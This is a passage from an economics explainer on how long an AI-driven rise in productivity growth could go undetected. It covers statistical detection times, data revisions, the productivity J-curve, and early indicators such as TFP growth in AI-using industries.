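*Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two further signs: very cheap capital and accelerating wage growth. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and other data-centre supplies. Those prices may fall again when the memory shortage ends. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the past year, less than a third as fast as productivity. For now, both prices and wages are evidence against acceleration.

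### How long could an acceleration stay hidden?

Small changes in the growth rate take years to detect. Suppose that productivity growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points because of, for example, recessions and measurement errors. If these deviations are independent, the typical error in an average over n years is 1.5/√n percentage points. The table shows how many years of data economists would need for a rise in the trend to be twice that error.

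| Rise in yearly productivity growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 1.5 points | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 |

The revival of the 1990s raised growth by about 1.5 points, so by this rule it should have become clear around 1999, which is roughly what happened. Jorgenson and colleagues noted in 2008 that early studies had found information technology relatively unimportant, and that economists changed their minds only after the investment boom of the late 1990s.

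Even hyperbolic growth could escape notice at first. If growth started at 2% a year and rose along a hyperbola that reached infinity in year 50, it would still be only 2.5% in year 10. A decade of seemingly steady growth therefore can't rule out such a path, though it would count strongly against faster ones, such as GATE's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027, which would be obvious within months.

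Late and incomplete data add to the delay. The government first estimated GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised the estimate to 4.3% four weeks later. Some corrections take years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not use revised benchmark data on manufacturing output for 2022 and 2023 until its December 2026 release.

Companies may also look less productive while they learn to use AI. If a hospital's staff spend a month reorganising their work around a new system, statisticians count their hours but not the knowledge they gain. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues call the result a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is lower at first and rises later, when the investment starts to increase output. This can explain disappointing data for a while, but the explanation becomes weaker every year that measured productivity doesn't rise as predicted.

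In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) advises looking for early indicators instead of waiting for the national totals. The most useful one for the design loop would be TFP growth that keeps rising for several years in industries that use AI but don't make it, such as health care or law. Wages for the tasks humans still do would probably rise faster too.

A slowdown in data-centre construction would be another test. Furman estimates that losing both the construction boom and the AI stock gains would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. If output per hour kept growing by 3% or more through such a slump, it would be much harder to argue that AI adds to growth only through construction.
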